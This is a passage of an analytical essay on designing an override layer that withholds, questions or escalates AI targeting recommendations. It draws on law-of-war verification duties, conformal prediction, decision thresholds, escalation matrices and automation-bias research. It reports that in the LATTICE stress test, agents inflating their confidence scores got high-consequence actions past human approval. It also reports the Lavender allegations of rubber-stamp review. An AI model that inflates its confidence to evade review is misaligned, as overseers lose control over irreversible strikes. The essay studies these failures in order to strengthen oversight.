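In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) finds at least four steps that the article involves but doesn't list. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the facts make the object a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. Sari calls this last step individuation.

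A layer that records which step is incomplete can send a more useful request:

- If nobody has seen the truck's roof, the layer should ask for another image.
- If the only report of a supply convoy comes from one informer, someone needs to check the informer, because another image of the truck won't show whether he is reliable.
- If everyone agrees on what the truck is carrying but not on whether that makes it a lawful target, the case belongs with a commander and a lawyer.
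- If the drone lost the truck behind a barn and now sees a truck on the far side, someone has to establish that it is the same truck.

The duty to verify applies to the specific object. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but that doesn't settle whether the vehicle in the image is a launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot finish verifying the target at launch, because the weapon has not yet found it. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments before they activate the weapon. Sari replies that this position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept. He would let a machine perform any of the four steps it can perform well enough.

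The dispute matters less in decision support, where an officer decides on a truck that is already in view. Sari's point about timing still applies, though, since approving "military trucks on this road" yesterday does not verify the truck that is there today.

What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. The treaty's drafters rejected an absolute duty to ensure that every target is military. When deciding whether to gather more information, an attacker may consider the danger to its own forces and the other demands on its drones. Algeria declared in 1989 that it interprets "feasible" in light of the circumstances and the information available, according to the entry *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

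States also disagree about how much doubt may remain. Sari compares several positions:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | Only substantial doubt protects the target |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

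Sari agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that no fixed level of certainty is correct, because the level required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistaken identification. He also argues that a machine gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it withholds an attack whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether that level is high enough is then a question about how the machine is programmed. Sari cites Damian Copeland for the opposing view that words such as "doubt" presuppose human thought, so a state may reserve such rules for people. An override layer largely avoids this objection because it can only withhold recommendations, and the officer can still doubt any that it passes.

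### Classifiers that can decline to answer

An ordinary classifier always gives an answer. If it has learned only trucks and tanks, it will label a tractor as one or the other. A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so in papers from 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most later work to those papers.

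Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and declining costs *c*. If *p* is the probability that a truck is military, answering "military" has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. That is cheaper than declining only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. The same reasoning applies to the other label, so Chow's rule for two labels is:

- answer "military" if *p* > 1 − *c*
- decline if *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*
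- answer "not military" if *p* < *c*

With *c* = 0.2, the classifier declines whenever *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If *c* is above 0.5, it never declines, because even a random guess has an expected loss of only 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability is irrelevant once it crosses a threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer here. Errors in the score therefore matter most when they move a case across a threshold.

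Chow's rule assumes that the scores are true probabilities. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call the rule inappropriate when a model only estimates those probabilities from data, as classifiers in targeting do. They prefer a method by Francesco Tortorella that sets the threshold from the classifier's measured rates of true and false detections. The quality of that threshold depends on the quality of the test cases used to measure those rates.

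The survey separates two reasons for declining to label an object. In ambiguity rejection, the available features don't distinguish the labels. An army ambulance and a cargo truck on the same chassis may look identical from the side. More training on side views won't help, but a view from above might. In novelty rejection, the object is unlike anything in the training data. It may be a new type of vehicle, the product of a broken sensor or an image an enemy designed to deceive.

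Most standard classifiers can detect ambiguity between labels but not unfamiliar objects. They learn where the border between two labels runs, but not which regions the training data covered, so an unfamiliar object far from the border can receive a very high confidence score. A layer that relied on the score alone would pass it. The layer therefore needs a separate novelty detector, whose alarm should trigger a different request from the one used for ambiguous cases, such as asking an analyst who knows the enemy's vehicles.

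### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed, returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Set aside *n* labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on.
2. For each example, subtract the score of its true label from 1.
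3. Sort the results and take the *k*-th smallest as the limit *q*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses the user will tolerate.
4. For a new object, include every label with a score of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 examples and α = 0.10, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest result is 0.70, every label scoring at least 0.30 enters the set. A truck scored 0.90 for "military" and 0.10 for "protected" receives only the first label, while one scored 0.60 and 0.40 receives both. On average, at least 90 percent of the sets will contain the true label with any classifier, even if its scores are poorly calibrated.

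Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a reject option by accepting sets with one label and declining the rest. They treat a set with two labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty, but ambiguity can also produce an empty set. If the limit in the example were 0.35, a label would need a score of at least 0.65. The truck's two labels scored 0.60 and 0.40, so its set would be empty even though the classifier is only uncertain between two familiar labels.

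A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers all the sets together, while a targeting system would act only on those with a single label. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows that these single-label sets can be unreliable even when the guarantee holds. A system can reach 90 percent coverage with 80 percent correct single labels, 10 percent wrong single labels and 10 percent double sets, or with 90 percent double sets and 10 percent wrong single labels. In the second case, all the single-label sets are wrong.

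A double set always contains the truth and an empty set never does. So if the overall miss rate is exactly α, the error rate among single labels is

(α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets)

This gives 11 percent for the first system and 100 percent for the second. A designer can calculate the figure after testing but cannot set it by choosing α.

Averages also hide failures on rare objects, and protected vehicles are often rare. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, added conformal sets to software that checks passport photographs against 14 criteria. Their layer rejects a photograph if any criterion shows a confident violation, accepts it if all 14 are confidently met, and otherwise asks for a retake. This is close to the order of veto, seek information and pass. On synthetic faces,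 the sets contained the true label about 90 percent of the time overall, but in only 37 percent of actual violations of one criterion.

Separate limits for each label raised average coverage of violations to between 89 and 92 percent on every criterion. But ordinary thresholds, tuned on the same set-aside examples as the conformal limits, rejected fewer good photographs at similar retake rates. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova required a guarantee across all 14 criteria at once, the layer had to retake nearly every photograph. An override layer with many learned detectors could likewise end up requesting information about almost everything.

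Separate limits also need examples of each label. With α = 0.10, the method needs at least 9 labelled ambulances before it can leave "ambulance" out of any set. With fewer, every set would include "ambulance", so the method could never label a truck as only military. Dividing the same 10 percent among 14 detectors raises the minimum to 139 for each detector. Few forces will have that many images of enemy ambulances from the current front.

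### When conditions change

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new cases and the calibration examples could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. Mehrtens and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails. They trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and coverage fell below the promised level on images from two other clinics. Coverage also fell short when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportions of the labels. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage there.

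A force that moves to another region could recalibrate too, provided someone there had labelled enough vehicles correctly. Separate limits for each label would stay valid if ambulances became more or less common, as long as the ambulances looked the same, but not under new camouflage, fog or a different camera. An enemy who learns which images the classifier handles badly can also produce more of them. This is an extreme form of the problem in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), where coverage drops because harder cases have become more frequent.

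Violations of exchangeability are "all too common" even without an opponent, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) tested one repair on standard image collections in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. It recovers some of the lost coverage by making the prediction sets larger, which leads to more requests for information.

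In *Beyond Confidence* (2025), a paper on cameras and laser scanners for autonomous vehicles, the system abstained in 13.5 percent of cases, rising to 63.4 percent as conditions worsened. At those rates, a targeting cell with 200 recommendations a day would go from making 27 requests for information to making about 127. The increase would probably come in the same weather that grounds the cell's drones.

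### What another look is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a new observation reduces the expected loss from a decision.

A classifier scores a vehicle 0.90 for "military cargo truck", and the score is well calibrated. To keep the example simple, assume that every military truck is a lawful target and that every other vehicle with this label is an ambulance. The loss is 100 units for recommending a strike on an ambulance and 5 units for withholding a recommendation on a military truck.

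Recommending has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, and withholding has one of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5. The two are equal when

100(1 − *p*) = 5*p*, so *p* = 100/105 ≈ 0.952

The score is below this threshold, so the system withholds, at an expected loss of 4.5.

Now suppose a second sensor is available. It reports "military" for 90 percent of military trucks and for 10 percent of ambulances, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. For 1,000 vehicles scored 0.90, the results would be:

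| Second sensor reports | Military trucks | Ambulances | Better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Military" | 810 | 10 | Recommend | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| "Not military" | 90 | 90 | Withhold | 90 × 5 = 450 |

The total is 1,450, or 1.45 per vehicle. The second look cuts the expected loss from 4.5 to 1.45, so it is worth up to 3.05 units of delay, fuel or risk to the drone.

Most of this value depends on the two sensors making independent errors. If the second sensor repeats every error of the first, it reports "military" for all 1,000 vehicles. The probability then stays at 0.90, the system still withholds, and the second look has no value.

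The second sensor's report loses all its value long before it copies the first one completely. If the second sensor repeats the first one's answer in a fraction *r* of cases and judges independently in the others, acting on its reports gives an expected loss of 1.45 + 8.55*r*, which exceeds 4.5 once *r* is greater than about 0.36. A second camera with the same training data, pointed at the same side of the truck, could easily share that many errors. This result supports the Danish military guidance cited by Sari, which calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.

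The law does not authorize assigning civilian lives a numerical value relative to delay. The figures of 100 and 5 have no legal basis, and the example only shows how the options compare under those assumed values. The recommendation also depends on these figures. If the designer had entered 20 instead of 100, the threshold would have been 0.80, and a system that had to decide on the first score would have recommended the strike.

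The model can also conflict with the duty to verify. Above a score of about 0.994, even a contrary report from the second sensor would leave the probability above the threshold, so a second look has no value in the model. But Article 57 contains no exemption for high scores. If a drone is already overhead and can check the roof with no downside, the check is feasible and the attacker has to make it. It is sensible for commanders and lawyers to set the evidence that every strike requires, and for the calculation to help choose which available sensor to use first.

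### When to stop asking

A stopping rule sets in advance when the search for information ends. The rule is easier to follow if probabilities are written as odds. The score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the truck is military, and the threshold of 100/105 means odds of 20 to 1. Each independent report of "military" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each contrary report divides them by 9.

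One confirming report raises the odds to 81 to 1, and the search can stop. One contrary report lowers them to 1 to 1. The system would then need two confirmations in a row to clear the threshold, because the first would only bring the odds back to 9 to 1. Statisticians call this kind of procedure a sequential test.

Asking only whether the next look is worthwhile can end the search too early. Suppose a wrong recommendation carries a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold for recommending then rises to odds of 200 to 1. One confirming report cannot raise the odds that far, so a single look has no value. Two confirming reports would raise them to 729 to 1, and planning both looks together cuts the expected loss from 4.5 to about 1.86. The stopping rule should therefore consider every sequence of looks that the force can still carry out.

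For an override layer, the search can end in three ways:

- The evidence meets the requirement. The information rule becomes FALSE, and the layer evaluates all its rules again.
- The evidence points against the strike, or no remaining source could change the result. The recommendation stays withheld.
- Time runs out. The recommendation stays withheld, and the record shows which question nobody answered.

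People will push hardest for an exception to the third ending. If each minute of delay loses half a unit of value, a look worth 3.05 units is worthwhile only if it takes about six minutes or less. Waiting loses almost nothing when the target is a truck parked overnight, but a rocket launcher may fire and leave. Sari accepts that a human check can take so long that the military advantage disappears. He argues that the law does not require the check in that case if the machine can verify the target to the required standard and the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

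That argument changes who verifies the target, but someone must still verify it. A deadline may make a particular check infeasible, and a commander may then have to judge on the available evidence. The missing fact is still unknown, so a timer should never change UNKNOWN to FALSE. An unanswered request to a person should likewise remain a reason to withhold.

Sari describes a design for a weapon that has to act alone, in which it breaks off the attack as soon as it detects a risk to civilians. This avoids judgements the machine cannot make but severely limits the weapon's military use. The same default would suit a weapon that has run out of time to gather information.

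An answer can expire while the layer waits for another. If an image of the road is valid for only five minutes and a drone then takes eight minutes to photograph the roof, the road image will expire before the roof image arrives. A layer that requests the two images one after the other could keep repeating these requests indefinitely. It should request facts that expire quickly at the same time, after it has obtained the others.

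### Looking for evidence against the strike

Seeking more information can make a mistake more likely if the analyst looks only for confirmation. Suppose an analyst wants the strike to go ahead and keeps ordering images until one comes back "military". The second sensor has an error rate of 10 percent, so the chance that it labels an ambulance "military" at least once in five independent looks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. An officer who sees only the last image will think the chance of a false label was 10 percent.

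The layer can prevent this by counting every result. Four contrary reports and one confirmation would shift the odds from 9 to 1 against the vehicle being an ambulance to 81 to 1 in favor. The system should also record each request before the result arrives, so that nobody can quietly drop an unwelcome result.

The choice of question can bias a search even when the analyst reports every answer. If 95 percent of the army's cargo trucks and 95 percent of its ambulances have the same type of axle, finding that axle multiplies the odds between the two by 0.95/0.95, or 1. The finding would look like corroboration in a report, and ten like it would look like a strong case, but the odds would still be 9 to 1. It would be much more informative to ask whether the roof has an emblem or whether soldiers have loaded stretchers, because the answers differ between the two kinds of vehicle.

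Classifiers can build this bias into the search. Sari contrasts the Harpy, an Israeli munition that finds radars by their emissions, with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, another Israeli munition, which recognises targets by learned visual features. A hostile radar emission defines the Harpy's category of target, and the attack stops if the radar falls silent. Learned features, however, are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. If a model has learned to recognise military trucks by their chassis, further images will mostly confirm that the vehicle has that chassis.

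Each request for information should name a fact that would stop the strike, such as "stretchers are visible", and a source able to detect it. It should also state beforehand what it would mean if the source doesn't detect that fact. A clear view of an unmarked vehicle roof is some evidence against an ambulance, but a view blocked by smoke is no evidence either way.

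## Escalating a case to a person

When a case needs a decision rather than more evidence, the override layer must send it to the right person with a clear question and hold the strike until that person answers.

### What triggers an escalation

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes search-and-rescue drones that consult a human operator about actions that are uncertain, costly or ethically complex. Cost and ethics are just as relevant in targeting, but uncertainty is a weaker reason to escalate there because an override layer can often resolve it by requesting information.

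One of their triggers would be dangerous in a targeting system. The software gives each of five search strategies a probability. If one strategy clearly leads, with 65 percent in their example, a drone needs approval to abandon it. If four strategies are almost level, at 21 to 23 percent each, the drone may switch among them without approval and only has to notify the operator. This is sensible in a rescue, where all four are reasonable and the drone can switch back. But if a vehicle is almost equally likely to be a cargo truck or an ambulance, the software should have less freedom to act.

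For the hypothetical truck outside the village, a designer might choose these triggers:

| Trigger | Who receives the case | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The truck is inside the border zone | Duty officer at headquarters | Does headquarters approve a strike here? |
| Civilians are at risk and nobody has assessed the harm | Commander with authority over strikes of this kind | Would the expected harm be excessive? |
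| Staff agree on the facts but not on what the law says about them | Commander and legal officer | Is the truck a lawful target? |
| Someone has pressed the "doubt" button | Officer who did not propose the target | Is the doubt justified? |

Each trigger needs a named recipient for every hour of the day. If the layer sends all four questions to a shared inbox, the first person to open a case may lack the authority to decide it.

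### The LATTICE matrix

*LATTICE* (Calboreanu, 2026) combines explicit rules with a confidence score to decide when a person must review an AI agent's action. Calboreanu tested the design on software for authorised cyberattacks and did not develop it for targeting.

The rules return a verdict of allow, block or escalate. The agent also reports a score between 0 and 1. With the default thresholds for a group of four units, a score of 0.90 or more is high and a score below 0.60 is low.

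| Confidence | Rules allow | Rules block | Rules escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Action runs without approval | Action stops | Person reviews |
| Medium | Person must approve | Action stops | Person reviews |
| Low | All operations stop, operator notified | All operations stop, operator notified | All operations stop, operator notified |

Confidence can only add restrictions in this matrix, since no score turns a block into a review. Two parts of the matrix would have to change for targeting. An officer already reviews every recommendation that passes, so "runs without approval" would become the ordinary review, and medium confidence would send the case to someone more senior. The bottom row would have to withhold only the recommendation in question, because otherwise one blurred image of a truck would halt every other case.

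The score is a weighted average of five factors: how clear the goal is, how well the tool suits it, how many of the required constraints the action can satisfy, how thoroughly the agent has assessed the risks, and whether similar actions have succeeded before. Calboreanu calls it a triage heuristic rather than a calibrated estimate of risk. A high average can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, an action that scores 1 on four factors and 0.5 on constraints still averages 0.90.

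LATTICE guards against inflated scores with a ceiling:

effective confidence = min(agent's score, ceiling)

The governing software calculates the ceiling from facts that the agent does not control, such as whether the action is irreversible or has no precedent. In a constructed stress test, 57 percent of high-consequence actions ran without approval when there was no ceiling, and 71 percent did when the agent also inflated its scores. No high-consequence action ran without approval when the ceiling was in place. A strike is irreversible, so a similar ceiling in targeting would send every strike to a person.

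In a larger evaluation, four language models planned 4,000 sequences of actions, and LATTICE escalated or blocked every action, safe or unsafe. Calboreanu attributes this to a mismatch between the format that the rules required and the one that the models used. The evaluation had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would have decided the escalated cases well.

### Learning to defer

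Fixed thresholds ignore how good the reviewer is. In "learning to defer", a model learns from past cases which ones a particular person handles better than it does. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Mozannar and Sontag set out the ideal rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). If every mistake is equally costly, the model should defer on case *x* when

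P(person is right | *x*) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | *x*)

Chow's rule used a fixed penalty for declining to answer, but here the penalty is the person's chance of being wrong, which varies from case to case.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 vehicle images, 800 are clear and 200 are partly obscured. The model correctly labels 95 percent of the clear images and 70 percent of the obscured ones. An analyst correctly labels 93 percent of the clear images and 85 percent of the obscured ones.

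| Who decides | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 760 + 140 = 900 |
| Analyst alone | 744 + 170 = 914 |
| Model for clear images, analyst for obscured ones | 760 + 170 = 930 |

Dividing the work between the model and the analyst produces fewer mistakes than relying on either alone, and the analyst sees only 200 images. But if haste or fatigue pushed the analyst's accuracy from 85 percent to below 70 percent, deferring the obscured images would produce more mistakes than leaving them to the model.

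Targeting data is poorly suited to this kind of training because the model needs past cases with both the person's answer and the truth, and a force often cannot find out who was inside a vehicle it has destroyed. Some cases must also go to a person however accurate the model is. The border case goes to headquarters because headquarters has reserved the decision, so even a model that predicted its answers perfectly would have no authority to decide. A learned deferral model can therefore safely add escalations beyond those the written rules require, but it should not remove any.

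### What the reviewer sees

The rescue drones send their operator the images and locations of clues, the proposed action with its reasons, and an estimate of its cost. LATTICE shows a structured record of the action instead of the agent's own explanation, because a polished explanation can persuade an operator to approve a harmful action.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, gives a legal reason to show an officer more than a finished recommendation. Deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities requires knowing what that person is doing and in what circumstances. A targeting system that produces ready-made target profiles has already selected the features it treats as relevant, which may not be the ones that matter in law. Villar argues that an officer who approves such a profile provides only "nominal input". She has no such objection to systems that present the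 information and leave people to decide who or what is a lawful target.

Her argument is strongest against a screen that shows a name, a score and an "approve" button. It is less persuasive against decision support in general, since a system can propose a target and also show the evidence behind it. For the truck with three civilians nearby, the screen could start with the question of whether the expected harm would be excessive. It could then show the latest images and their ages, any evidence against the strike, the unanswered question about the medical emblem, and alternatives such as waiting until the civilians leave.

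### When nobody answers

An escalated action in LATTICE stays suspended until an operator decides. A targeting layer needs the same default, because if no response counted as approval, strikes would be least supervised when staff were busiest.

A timer can still alert the recipient again after, say, five minutes and send the case to a deputy with the same authority after ten. It should never send the case to someone with less authority just because that person is free. If the deadline passes, the case stays blocked and the record shows "no answer", so that nobody mistakes the silence for a refusal. A late answer, like any other, triggers a new evaluation.

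Blocking a recommendation can also lead to deaths. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, asked experts about a weapon protecting soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road. The weapon detects people behind a rock 300 metres away, aiming at the soldiers. Depending on the version of the scenario, it asks permission to engage or attacks by itself. The study had only 12 usable responses, so it is weak evidence of what experts in general prefer, but its scenario shows why a ten-minute deadline cannot suit every case. The block should apply only to the system's recommendation. The soldiers must remain free to defend themselves under their own orders, and the system should warn them immediately, which is another option in the study.

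### Experiments on automation bias

Escalation depends on the reviewer noticing what the software missed. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, can make this less likely.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event that both groups' instruments showed, those students responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. An officer who treats a pass from the override layer as an all-clear could make the same kind of mistake.

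Professional training helps people catch wrong suggestions from an AI system, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent and 46 percent correctly.

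People can also trust an aid too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated military task, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off as knowledge increased further.

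Screen design can reduce reviewers' over-reliance on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs on 199 people doing a nutrition task. Designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a force that chooses its software by user preference may choose badly. A targeting screen could likewise hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

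None of these experiments involved officers deciding on real strikes, so their percentages do not apply to targeting. But the effect halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, and it would probably affect officers too.

### Measuring the person's contribution

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure how much a person influences an outcome. They separate "role responsibility", the duties an organisation assigns to someone, from "causal responsibility", the person's actual effect on what happens. An officer can have full authority to refuse a strike, and take the blame if it goes wrong, but have very little effect on which strikes occur.

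The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is everything the machine produced, the person's share is

H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows *Y*. If the officer always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the fraction is zero.

Suppose a system examines many vehicles and recommends striking half of them, and an officer can refuse a recommendation but cannot add one.

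| Recommendations the officer refuses | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 62% |

Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when a person performs major functions, and that a policy of keeping "humans in the loop" is therefore misleading. The table supports their point that the label is misleading, since the same officer with the same authority could have a share of zero or 62 percent.

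The measure doesn't show whether the officer's contribution is any good. An officer who decided every case by coin toss would score 62 percent. An officer who studied each case for an hour and correctly agreed every time would score zero, and so would one who approved everything unread. The model also leaves out time, which matters a great deal when reviews are short. A low share is a good reason to examine a review process more closely, but it doesn't prove that the process has failed.

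### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claims about rushed review concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, which Yuval Abraham investigated for the magazines +972 and Local Call. According to his report, as excerpted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists of suspected militants, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said the human reviewers were often only a "rubber stamp" and would spend about 20 seconds on a target to confirm he was male. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who reviewed dozens of targets a day and claimed to have "zero added value as a human".

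CNN's Tara John writes that the investigation cited six Israeli intelligence officials and reported a 10 percent error rate for Lavender. Fortune (2024) reports that the list held up to 37,000 people, but notes that it could not verify the unnamed sources' account. If the error rate applied to the entire list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target is male would catch an error only if the person marked was a woman.

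The Israeli military rejects this account. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. It says its procedures require people to identify and approve each target and decide on the strike, with an individual assessment of the expected harm. A Lavender entry may not be the sole basis for an attack.

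The dispute is largely about what happened after the system marked someone, a question Elliott (2024) also raises in *Expedient or Reckless?*. The military's statement describes what its procedures require, while the sources describe what they say people did. Both could be accurate if officers under pressure completed each required step in seconds. The statement gives no review times and no count of how often analysts rejected a suggestion, and the investigation rests on testimony that outsiders cannot check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. The 20-second review is therefore a serious allegation that has not been established as the average.

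### How volume sets the review time

RUSI names automation bias, pressure for more targets and tired analysts as likely causes of cursory review. Volume alone could also produce it. Five reviewers working eight hours each, for example, have a total of 40 hours a day for review.

| Escalations a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 200 | 12 minutes |
| 2,000 | 72 seconds |
| 7,200 | 20 seconds |

A reviewer with 12 minutes may have time to study several images and call a colleague, but one with 72 seconds can do little more than read the summary. Increasing the number of recommendations without adding staff is enough to make reviews superficial, even if nobody orders it. Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 7,400 hours at 12 minutes each.

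The daily average also doesn't show busy periods. If 60 of the 200 cases arrive in one hour, five reviewers who each spend 12 minutes on a case can finish 25 in that hour. The other 35 will take another 84 minutes, even if no new cases arrive, and by then many of the images will be too old to use.

One response to having too many cases for people to review is to let software decide more of them. LATTICE lowers its upper threshold from 0.95 for one unit to 0.85 for sixteen, partly because operators could not keep up otherwise. Calboreanu also argues that larger deployments carry less risk per action. That may be true of some computer tasks, but a civilian in a truck is in no less danger because the force is considering a thousand other trucks. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target is "not feasible at all". If so, that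 is as much a reason to generate fewer targets as to let software decide more cases.

A force can instead fix the minimum review time and let the number of decisions vary. At 12 minutes each, the five reviewers would decide 200 of 2,000 escalations, and the other 1,800 would stay blocked. Commanders will dislike that result, but it makes the shortage of reviewers visible. Commanders could then add staff, limit how many recommendations the system makes or remove a rule that escalates cases needlessly. An enemy could overload the reviewers with false alarms, so the layer should process urgent cases first and report any sudden rise in escalations.

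### Control in the design or in each case

Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human review should not be the main safeguard. His example is a white van in a combat zone where intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. If an operator can judge the van by its movements and timing, he says, a model can in principle use the same cues. If the situation is too unusual for the model, he sees little reason to expect a stressed operator to do better. He thinks commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than second-guess individual decisions.

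*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about close ground combat. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos believes that software which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants a person to make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes judgement that more data and computing power will not provide.

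His own story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since an experienced leader with several agreeing sources made the mistake. It better supports combining the two. If the sensors had recorded conflicting evidence, a rule that checks for contradictions could have paused the engagement and flagged the specific conflict for him to review.

Santoro's criticism concerns an operator who has very little time and "no more information than the system itself possesses". It applies fully to a 20-second check of a target profile, but much less when the layer sends a border case to a headquarters that knows about negotiations with the neighbouring state, or gives an analyst 12 minutes and access to another source. Escalation is worthwhile if the recipient has information, time or authority that the system lacks. If a designer can't name any of these for a given trigger, the trigger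 should lead to a veto or a request for information instead.

Commanders can decide before a mission how much evidence a target needs, but they can't settle proportionality in advance because it depends on the circumstances of each strike.

Monitoring is also limited because it can detect a fault only after the system has made mistakes. Suppose a system normally selects the wrong target in 5 percent of strikes, and a fault raises this to 15 percent. After 20 strikes with the fault, the monitors would expect about three wrong targets. But a healthy system would produce three or more about 8 percent of the time by chance, so the monitors could not be sure there was a fault, even if they knew whether every target had been correct. A force can use monitoring to decide when to withdraw a faulty classifier, but not to protect the people hit in those first strikes.

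## Testing the layer and putting it through legal review

Monitoring finds faults only once an override layer is in use, so a force should find as many as it can beforehand. Exhaustive checks can show that the rules run as written, but only separate tests on real objects can show whether the predicates describe the world accurately.

The perception objection to override layers is that a rule protects only what a detector, a list or a person has recognised as protected. This is correct, but its importance depends on how often recognition fails, which testers can measure.

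### What a detector lets through

In an invented example, a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations in a week. Of these, 40 concern protected objects, such as ambulances that the classifier has mistaken for army trucks, and the other 960 concern lawful targets. A detector looks for signs of protected status, and each alarm produces a veto. The detector catches 90 percent of the protected objects (its recall) and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the lawful targets.

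The detector catches 36 of the 40 protected objects and wrongly flags 48 lawful targets, which makes 84 vetoes, most of them mistaken. The other 4 protected objects go through to the officer, which is still a large improvement on all 40 going through.

However, the 90 percent figure probably comes from a test on ambulances in general, and an ambulance reaches the layer only after the classifier has mistaken it for a truck. Suppose the test used 1,000 images of ambulances, 800 clear and 200 blurred. The detector found the emblem in 780 of the clear images and 120 of the blurred ones, or 90 percent overall. The classifier recognised every ambulance in the clear images but mistook 40 of the blurred ones for trucks. Only those 40 become recommendations. If the detector does as well on them as on blurred images generally, its recall is 60 percent, and the layer lets 16 through.

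The detector is no worse than before, but its cases are harder because both models use the same image. If their errors overlapped completely, all 40 would get through.

| Safeguard | Correct vetoes | False vetoes | Protected objects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Detector with 90% recall | 36 | 48 | 4 |
| Detector with 60% recall | 24 | 48 | 16 |
| Detector with 60% recall and a medical list | 32 | 48 | 8 |

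The last row assumes that the list has no wrong entries and contains half of the protected objects, regardless of how clearly the camera saw them. To match that result using the image alone, engineers would have to raise the detector's recall on blurred images from 60 to 80 percent.

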